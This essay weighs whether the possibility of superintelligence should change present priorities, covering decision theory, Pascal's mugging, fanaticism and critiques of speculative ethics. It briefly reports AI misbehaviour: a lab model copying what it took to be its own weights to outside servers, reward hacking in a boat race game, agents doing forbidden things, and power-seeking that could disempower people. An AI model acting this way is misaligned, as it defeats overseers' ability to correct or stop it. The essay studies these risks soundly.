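# Should the Possibility of Highly Autonomous AI Change Present Priorities?

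## What the question asks

Highly autonomous AI pursues long tasks and makes its own plans with little human direction. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company leaders and politicians disagree about how far and how fast AI will move from high autonomy towards superintelligence, and about what the resulting systems would do. They also disagree about whether the mere plausibility of such systems is a reason for laboratories, governments and funders to work on different things today, which better forecasts alone would not settle.

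### From today's agents to superintelligence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that can perform complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Such agents already exist. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The best models now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). They do worse where success is hard to check. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed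 for them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The hypothetical part of the question is a far more capable agent that people could no longer direct or stop.

There is no single agreed threshold for superintelligence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines it as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors. American lawmakers have proposed lower thresholds, which a system that only equalled people might meet. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a system would qualify if it could work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways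 that could plausibly escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a still lower threshold, requiring only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks or be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

A highly intelligent AI system may have little autonomy, and vice versa. A chess program outplays every human but does nothing between games, while a mediocre agent can run unattended for days. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, includes Anthony Aguirre's argument that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

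Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users want it to pursue. It does not require malice or consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It steered in circles, collecting points, and did not win. Misalignment can occur even when the reward is well chosen, because training never covers every situation. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place.

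Mistakes like these are harmless in a video game. The worry is that a comparable mismatch could do serious harm in a system with wide access to the world and the ability to resist correction. Specialists use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That is narrower than the "catastrophic risk" Bales and colleagues discuss, which also includes other globally devastating harms. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if people never recovered.

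### Possible, plausible, probable

Much of the dispute depends on what "can" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates several meanings of "cannot". Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. And one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has yet built a fast enough plane. Engineers could overcome only the last of these limits.

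Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that people who study the future professionally often use the three words in his title interchangeably. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility²*, orders them on a scale from what is logically possible to what is real. One event can illustrate the levels that matter most. Suppose that an AI system copies itself onto computers its developers do not control, and keeps running after they try to shut it down.

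This event is *logically possible* because its description contains no contradiction. That is a very weak condition. Time travel meets it, according to Nordmann, and so does a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan.

The event is *technically possible* if it also fits the laws of nature, the conditions of this planet and what humans are capable of. Software can be copied and computers can be rented, so it would be hard to deny that the event is technically possible. Nordmann adds a further level, feasibility, which covers the constraints of a particular time, such as money, law and existing infrastructure. Identity checks at cloud-computing companies are one such constraint.

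Calling the event *plausible* requires a specific reason to think it might happen. Bengio and colleagues give one. In at least one laboratory study, a model that was given the opportunity copied to new servers the code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) that researchers had presented to it as its own. A single result under arranged conditions is little guide to how often anything similar would happen outside the laboratory, but unlike the mere absence of a contradiction, it bears on this event in particular. Nordmann's own test for plausibility is that we "should not be terribly surprised" if the event happened.

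A claim about how *probable* the event is needs a number, or at least a rough magnitude. Anyone who claims that "there is a one in fifty chance of this by 2035" should explain where the one in fifty comes from. A plausible event may have a low probability, or no probability that anyone can defend. Bengio and colleagues take roughly the latter view of loss of control. They report that some experts think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible while others think them implausible, and that the likelihood is uncertain but the severity could be extreme. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, well short of proof.

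It is easy to confuse whether something is possible with how likely it is. Nordmann's example is the attitude that "what can be done, will be done", which treats technical possibility as near-certainty without any argument. Sceptics can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a disaster is not a serious possibility because nobody has a reliable probability for it. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that goes straight from "this may happen" to "so we should act".

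Nordmann also argues that high stakes do not make a remote event plausible. Risk assessors routinely multiply probability by impact, so a rare disaster can count as much as a common nuisance, but he refuses to treat plausibility this way. His example is the suggestion that a particle collider in Geneva might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. The size of the loss gives no reason to believe the suggestion. Someone who fears superintelligence can accept this and still argue that, once there is some independent reason to believe in the danger, its size should count heavily in deciding what to do.

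Many arguments about AI concern what would be plausible in a world that already contains superintelligence, and that world may or may not come about. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared. Bostrom and colleagues explicitly assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and analyse what would follow for policy, so their conclusions are conditional. To estimate the overall chance of an outcome, a reader has to multiply its probability given superintelligence by the probability that superintelligence arrives. To use invented figures, if superintelligence had a one in five chance of arriving, and disaster a one in four chance given that it arrived, the chance of disaster by that route would be one in twenty. Nordmann's complaint is that people ignore the first probability and treat the second as the overall chance.

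### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrower sense than most people do. In a decision under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. In a decision under uncertainty, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has only imprecise probabilities for them, or none. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005), an essay on nanotechnology, adds a third category, great uncertainty, in which the chooser also lacks other information that textbook problems take for granted.

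Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion. If the loss has a known probability of one in a hundred, the safeguard has an expected value of $10 million (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability), and the government should buy it. The break-even probability is one in a thousand. If the probability could instead be anywhere between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten, the safeguard is worth somewhere between $10,000 and $100 million, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to buy it. Under great uncertainty, the government cannot even set up the calculation, because it does not know whether the safeguard would work or might cause a different loss, and there may be a better option that nobody has thought of.

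Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, all of which appear in the debate about superintelligence. The options are unclear, because nobody can list every way to govern machines that do not yet exist. The consequences are also unclear. Experts disagree, so outsiders are unsure whom to trust. And people have not settled the relevant values, such as how much the loss of future generations should count compared with harm to people alive today.

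The hopes are as uncertain as the fears. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could plausibly raise economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude, but nobody can attach a well-founded probability to that either. Hansson noticed that enthusiasts and critics in the nanotechnology debate each saw clearly how uncertain the other side's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of their own.

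In the decision theorist's vocabulary, "existential risk from AI" is therefore mostly a matter of uncertainty, and in places of great uncertainty, rather than risk. Present harms are closer to risk because people can count them, though not always well. Bengio and colleagues say that cases of AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

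### What changing priorities could mean

The most modest change would be to how money and researchers' time are spent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to recommend where effort in AI safety research should go. It covers both present and speculative dangers, including filters that remove images of child sexual abuse from training data and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which matter for preventing loss of control. Priorities also include how public attention is divided, which nobody sets by budget. A legislature, for example, has limited hours for hearings, so time spent on one danger is unavailable for others.

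The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of the largest AI systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least 1 million dollars a day for refusing. It would also have officials prepare options as drastic as nationalisation in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The drastic options therefore depend on a judgement that superintelligence is likely, while testing would begin without that judgement.

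The largest proposed change is to the pace of AI development. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

These measures differ greatly in how much is lost if the danger turns out not to be real. An unnecessary research grant wastes only the grant money, while a ban on a technology that would have been safe forgoes all its benefits, including any cures for disease. One can consistently support the grant and oppose the ban on the same evidence, so we can't answer "should this change our priorities?" until somebody specifies which priority and by how much. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

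### Why conflict is part of the question

The question has two parts. The first is how to weigh a speculative future against present concerns. The second is whether the prospect of highly autonomous AI intensifies conflict between agents with different goals, where "agents" includes people, companies and states as well as machines.

Some of that conflict would be between AI systems and humans. Bales and colleagues describe the standard worry that a system that seeks power to achieve its goals may compete with people for resources and influence, and may try to disempower them so that they cannot interfere. This conflict could arise without hostility, for example if both sides want the same electricity for different purposes.

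The rest would set humans against one another and could start before any superintelligence exists. Bostrom and colleagues describe a race in which developers compete to be first, cut their safety research and refuse delays for testing. In a footnote, they also consider circumstances that give two actors more reason than usual to harm each other. The general advice for such a case would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which they point out nobody would want everyone to follow.

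The two halves of the question are connected because how bad the future would be depends partly on how such agents would behave. A difference in goals might be harmful but survivable if an AI system and the people around it could strike bargains and keep them, but catastrophic if one side's best course were to seize what it could before the other did. Views about conflict therefore affect how high the stakes seem when weighed against present needs. Priorities can also affect conflict, since a government that announced superintelligence as its first priority might give its rivals a reason to hurry.

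People who have considered this question tend towards one of three positions. Some hold that even a small chance of extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future, justifies substantial effort on prevention now. Others would first address the harms that AI and other things are already causing, because the victims are real, the evidence is better, and talk of superintelligence can draw effort away from addressing those harms. A third group looks for measures that make sense on either view, such as better testing or a promise to make a specific sacrifice if a specified warning sign appears, so that people can act without first agreeing on the odds.

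## The case for acting on a small chance of catastrophe

People who would make superintelligence a priority now argue that it could plausibly end in disaster, though they rarely claim to know that it will. They think this risk deserves effort in advance because the stakes are very large, the loss would be permanent, preparation takes years and few people have begun. These reasons support one another. A society could wait and see if it could repair the damage afterwards, and it could wait until the danger was close if the safeguards took only a week to build.

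### What would be lost

The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing, and civilisation may be only a few thousand years into a very long history.

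The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quoted Parfit and put numbers on the difference. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at any one time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life. If a normal life lasts about 100 years, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose that some measure lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected gain is

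10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. The measure would almost certainly make no difference, yet by this reckoning it does as much good as saving 100 million people for sure.

Bostrom regards this as a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he arrives at 10⁵² lives. He then gives that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Multiplying these numbers gives 10³⁰ lives, but he reports the equivalent of 10²⁰. A reader asked about the discrepancy in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The conclusion is the same with either figure, though they differ by a factor of ten billion, which is a reason to be wary of conclusions that rest on numbers this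 large.

The sum also depends on the ethical assumption that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, the same cut in risk is worth 80 lives. Bostrom also gives reasons for concern that don't require adding up future lives. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. He also argues that people may still be confused about what is valuable, so they should keep open the chance of finding out. These are good reasons to care about extinction, but they can't be used to calculate a figure such as 100 million lives.

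### Why not wait?

Societies usually learn to manage a dangerous technology from its accidents. They see what went wrong, limit the damage and change the rules. Bostrom objects that this cannot work for existential catastrophes, even those that leave survivors, because the first failure is final.

A serious reply is that AI systems will fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could end humanity, and that people will learn from the smaller failures, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who reject most of the doubts they survey in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), answer that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system will fail. That answer shows only that Shah could be wrong. How much the finality of the loss should matter therefore depends on whether the early failures resemble the later ones and whether developers fix the causes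 or just the symptoms.

The best-known argument for starting early comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. Nobody would treat thirty years' notice of such an arrival as a reason to do nothing, but people do say that superintelligence is not worth worrying about yet because it is decades off.

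The comparison succeeds as an attack on that inference. It is less useful as evidence that advanced AI is coming, because the email announces the aliens' arrival, whereas sceptics dispute that advanced AI will arrive. Another difference favours Russell, since humanity could do nothing about the aliens' character, but people are designing the AI systems and can influence how they turn out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a second remark of Russell's, in which he likens those who trust that progress will stall to people driving towards a cliff in the belief that they will run out of petrol first.

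Some critics have compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat. They add that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems they are for. If so, researchers will need the time before superintelligence arrives, even if it is long.

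The computer scientist Michael Littman made a better objection in 2015. He said that proposing specific safeguards against so vague a threat was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers now have early systems to study, since some agents work unattended and occasionally do things their developers forbade. Littman's objection still applies to safeguards for a kind of system that nobody has built, and it is a reason to prefer work that would be useful across many designs.

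The last part of the case is neglect. When hardly anyone is working on a problem, an extra researcher can take up the most promising approach, while later arrivals have to choose from what is left. In August 2012, Bostrom counted fewer academic papers on human extinction than on dung beetles, *Star Trek* or zinc oxalate. He explained that this should be expected, because a country that pays to reduce the risk captures only a small part of the benefit, and future people, who would gain most, cannot pay at all. That explanation still holds, but neglect is now the most dated part of the case, because the count is fourteen years old and the *International AI Safety Report* alone has more than 100 expert contributors.

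### Hard to imagine, hard to rule out

The political scientist James Fearon, who is sceptical of some of the larger claims about AI and military power, has asked how anyone can "constructively define" something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he is discounting the threat for this reason, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

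Rendall and colleagues are right about the logic, because what people can picture depends on what they already know and doesn't limit what can happen. But the example comes with hindsight. Many more things that people once could not conceive of never appeared, though nobody could list them. The difficulty of imagining a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence for or against it. Rendall and colleagues also need a positive reason to take the risk seriously, and they point out that many leading AI experts, a good number of them independent of the industry, have publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their reply doesn't address the practical problem Fearon's question raises, which is that a government can't plan in much detail for something nobody can describe.

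Bostrom also argues against setting the probability very low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Such analyses sometimes contain hidden errors. If this one has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, and the disaster would have a one in a hundred chance in that case, then the overall chance is about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times the original figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Justifying a figure as low as one in a billion for a new and poorly understood technology therefore takes a great deal of knowledge, which no one has about superintelligence. Doubt about an analysis is a reason to distrust a very low figure, but it doesn't establish which higher figure is right.

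### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to this style of reasoning came from the people who use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and said he had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to bring back ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the amount instead. This doesn't persuade Pascal, because he thinks a stranger is far less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

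The mugger now claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them as promised. Pascal, who admits he could be mistaken, says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Since 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100, the expected return is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one happy day. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

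Something has plainly gone wrong, and the arithmetic has the same form as Bostrom's calculation about extinction, in which a tiny probability is multiplied by a payoff so large that the product is still large. Early on, Pascal defended himself by trusting the promise less as it grew. That works only if his trust shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows, and he has no principled way to guarantee it. The mugger even uses the point about hidden errors, reminding Pascal that everyone is fallible.

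*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the problem that doesn't rely on magic. The mugger wants a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. If a chance that small is enough to justify acting, almost anybody with a request can invoke the fate of humanity.

### What it costs to ignore tiny probabilities

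Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough gain above a certain but modest one. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can give to one of two charities. The first will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The second studies whether a form of matter called positronium could one day run conscious minds, and the donation has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours giving to the second, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion deeply counterintuitive, but argues that the ways of avoiding it are worse.

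*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that we can't escape the problem simply by ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Suppose someone offers you an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If you treat each way as a separate outcome, under this rule you would ignore them all and be indifferent to the offer. A repaired version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, which together have little probability, except to break ties. This avoids the absurdity but still faces a more general difficulty.

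Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the difficulty with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1% with each trade. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

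Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must have one of three unattractive implications. The first, which they call recklessness, is that we should accept the final ticket. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The second, which they call timidity, is that we should refuse one of the trades because no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is that a series of improvements can end somewhere no better than where it began.

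Ignoring tiny probabilities is a form of timidity, and its implications are worse than they look. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify it so that each success saves 10,000, except for one in a hundred, which saves 999. Almost anyone would accept. Now suppose the engineer repeats the modification, each time multiplying the usual result by ten and saving one fewer life in the rare exception. After 1,000 rounds, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. Each round was an improvement, yet a sufficiently timid theory implies that the original machine is better.

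Another way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit, so that very large payoffs stop adding much. The worth of what people do here then depends on how close the value the universe already contains is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have only trivial value because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt instead of remote galaxies, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it against two later critics.

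Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition behind the objection. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat that chance as zero are poor judges of what to do about a chance of one in a trillion. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions to count on a long shot succeeding. Wilkinson grants that this may be a sound reason for caution with one's own life, but finds it less convincing in ethics, where countless people make such choices and the average result matters.

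The debate is unresolved. Christian Tarsney has proposed a compromise, described in *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, on which morality requires neither the fanatical choice nor its opposite. But the probabilities in this debate, such as one in 10²¹, are far smaller than pessimistic estimates of any risk that governments currently discuss. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million, and accepted all the drawbacks of doing so, would still have to decide what to do about a chance of one in twenty.

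### Is the future as large as the sum assumes?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count in full. He disputes how much value is at stake. Bostrom multiplied the reduction in risk by all the lives that a billion years could hold, but surviving this century doesn't secure those lives, because humanity would still face the risks of the next one.

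In Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1 per cent.

In this model, a pessimist has no more reason than an optimist to cut this century's risk by a given fraction if the risk in later centuries stays the same. If each century is worth *v* and the risk is 20 per cent a century, getting through this one is worth 5*v*, the value of this century plus the four expected after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises the chance of getting through by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If the risk is only 2 per cent a century, getting through is worth 50*v*, but cutting this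 century's risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, which is worth 0.002 × 50*v*, again 0.1*v*. The pessimist has less reason to cut the risk by a given number of percentage points, since each point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent.

Bostrom assumes a billion people living for a hundred years each, which gives 10⁹ lives per century. If each century carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, surviving this one is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's estimate.

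Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the large values. Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last helps, but mainly if the risk is low. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is still worth only five-ninths of the present century when the risk starts at 20 per cent. The "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, helps more. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk stays at 20 per cent until the danger passes. The unit is the value of one century of human existence.

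| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

The value becomes very large only if the danger is both brief and followed by almost perfect safety. Thorstad doubts that it will be, because technology created the present danger and there will be more technology later. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad thinks the strongest argument for lasting safety is that richer societies will spend more on it. He replies that new safety technologies can also create dangers, since a device for deflecting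 asteroids away from Earth could be used to send them towards it.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside an argument that matters a great deal for superintelligence, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. Bostrom expects something similar, since a civilisation with superintelligent advice would be better at foreseeing danger. If so, the dangerous period could be short and civilisation very safe afterwards, and the numbers would again be top-heavy. But this adds another speculative claim to the argument, that if the technology most likely to cause the catastrophe did not cause it, that technology would prevent nearly all other catastrophes for a very long time.

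Even without that claim, Thorstad's simplest model does not undermine the case for measures that would noticeably reduce risk. A measure that cut this century's risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of the enormous value of a century of human existence. The model does undermine the claim that any reduction, however slight, outweighs every ordinary good. Thorstad suggests that a cut of one trillionth may be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

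### Where the small probabilities come in

This argument can involve a small chance that the catastrophe happens or a small chance that a particular action prevents it. In Pascal's mugging, only the mugger's word supports his offer, but most proponents of work on AI risk think the chance of catastrophe is not small. Bostrom reported 10 to 20 per cent as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century, and Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 per cent for a catastrophe from AI by 2070. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly describes the risks as arguably very significant and the amount by which someone might reduce them as tiny.

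The Pascal's mugging objection fails for a society deciding what to do as a whole. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a large research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk. The programme would then have a one in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. That chance is small, but it is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and the programme's expected benefit would be large even if only people now alive counted.

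The second number is still tiny for an individual. A donor who paid for a millionth of that programme would have about one chance in two billion of making the difference. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry replies that this is no more a mugging than voting is. A single vote rarely decides an election, but the votes together do, and few people think voters are fooled by the high stakes. The comparison holds only if the contributions together have a substantial effect, so it doesn't support an action whose effect would be negligible even if everybody joined in.

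The version of the argument that assumes a risk of several per cent therefore avoids the problem of Pascal's mugger, but it depends on that estimate. Bostrom acknowledges that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement, and Bales and colleagues note that others, including Thorstad, question whether the risk is that significant. The argument can tolerate a fair amount of error, since a good programme might still be worth its cost if the true chance were 0.1 per cent rather than 5. But if nobody could defend any figure, proponents would have to rely either on the vast stakes, as Pascal's mugger does, or on a rule for acting without probabilities, such as a precautionary principle.

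An expected-value calculation needs the direction of an effect as well as its size, and the direction is hard to know when the effect is very small. Bostrom warns that people could exploit talk of speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could increase the total risk. When a measure is supposed to change the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, nobody can tell whether it would raise or lower that chance. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ lives makes this problem worse, because it magnifies the expected harm as much as the expected benefit.

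## The case for putting present concerns first

People who would put present concerns first often object before anyone multiplies probabilities by stakes. They ask why an imagined future should compete for effort with harms that people are already suffering. This argument is older than today's debate about AI. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) gave the best-known version, which concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and the hope that it would one day give people better minds and bodies that did not age.

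### How "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann objected to a pattern of reasoning he called "foreshortening the conditional." Someone suggests a technology that might exist one day and describes a consequence that seems to demand attention now. People then discuss the consequence as though the technology were on its way.

His clearest example is immortality. If people ever learned to stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a reasonable claim about an imaginary world. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing is already complicit in murder. This turns the question into a duty to support a research programme, regardless of how likely the programme is to succeed. In another of his examples, some futurologists had argued that if machine intelligence led to ever greater machine agency, the criminal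 law would have to hold machines responsible for what they did.

Nordmann does not object to acting on forecasts, and he contrasts these cases with global warming. The forecast of warming didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of starting with an ethics for life under water. Both steps addressed questions about the present.

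Nordmann also distrusted forecasts that extend growth curves. In 2002, totally paralysed patients using a brain–computer interface could transmit 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this forecast drew its credibility from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers helped make that law true by using it as a plan, but technology in general follows no such plan. He also doubted that there was a single curve to extend, because controlling a device by concentrating may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

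Nordmann's complaint extends beyond nanotechnology to AI when somebody extrapolates from rising test scores to superintelligence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth. Few of the papers considered the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. The review's search ended in September 2024, so it missed the most recent work, and weak support for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

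Nordmann was less convincing about Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, as creationists do when they demand that biologists prove evolution beyond all doubt. But leaving human-level AI out of a picture of 2050 is also a forecast, and it needs reasons too. Events have so far favoured Bostrom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay in defence of looking ahead, notes that as late as mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow and brittle skills, whereas general-purpose models can now produce almost any content that a talented person could. Nordmann was right to demand evidence, but his judgement that human-level AI was an "incredible" future was a poor guide in this case.

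### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Even careful discussion of a remote future takes time that its participants could have spent on something else. Nordmann describes ethical concern as a scarce resource and gives examples of present issues that ethicists were overlooking. While they debated machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already treating patients with deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression. The treatment can also change a patient's mood.

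A nanotechnology book's editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip replied in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009) that this ignores the value of the other work the same people could have done. They added that worries about the most futuristic uses of a technology can cast a shadow over ordinary research. *Speculative Ethics* (King, Whitaker and Jones, 2011) gives the example of "grey goo", a 1986 scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the world. The engineer Eric Drexler, who invented it, later wished he had never coined the term, because the fears were interfering with current research. King and colleagues think it probably also took attention from more substantial questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

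The philosopher Rebecca Roache published the main reply in 2008. As King and colleagues describe her argument, some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good, and people need ethical analysis to tell which to avoid and which to pursue. If ethicists wait, they can only address the problems of technologies already developed, and scientists may spend years on a solution that turns out to be unacceptable. The argument leaves open which possibilities deserve attention, and nobody can examine them all. Hansson's tests for mere possibilities are one attempt to sort them.

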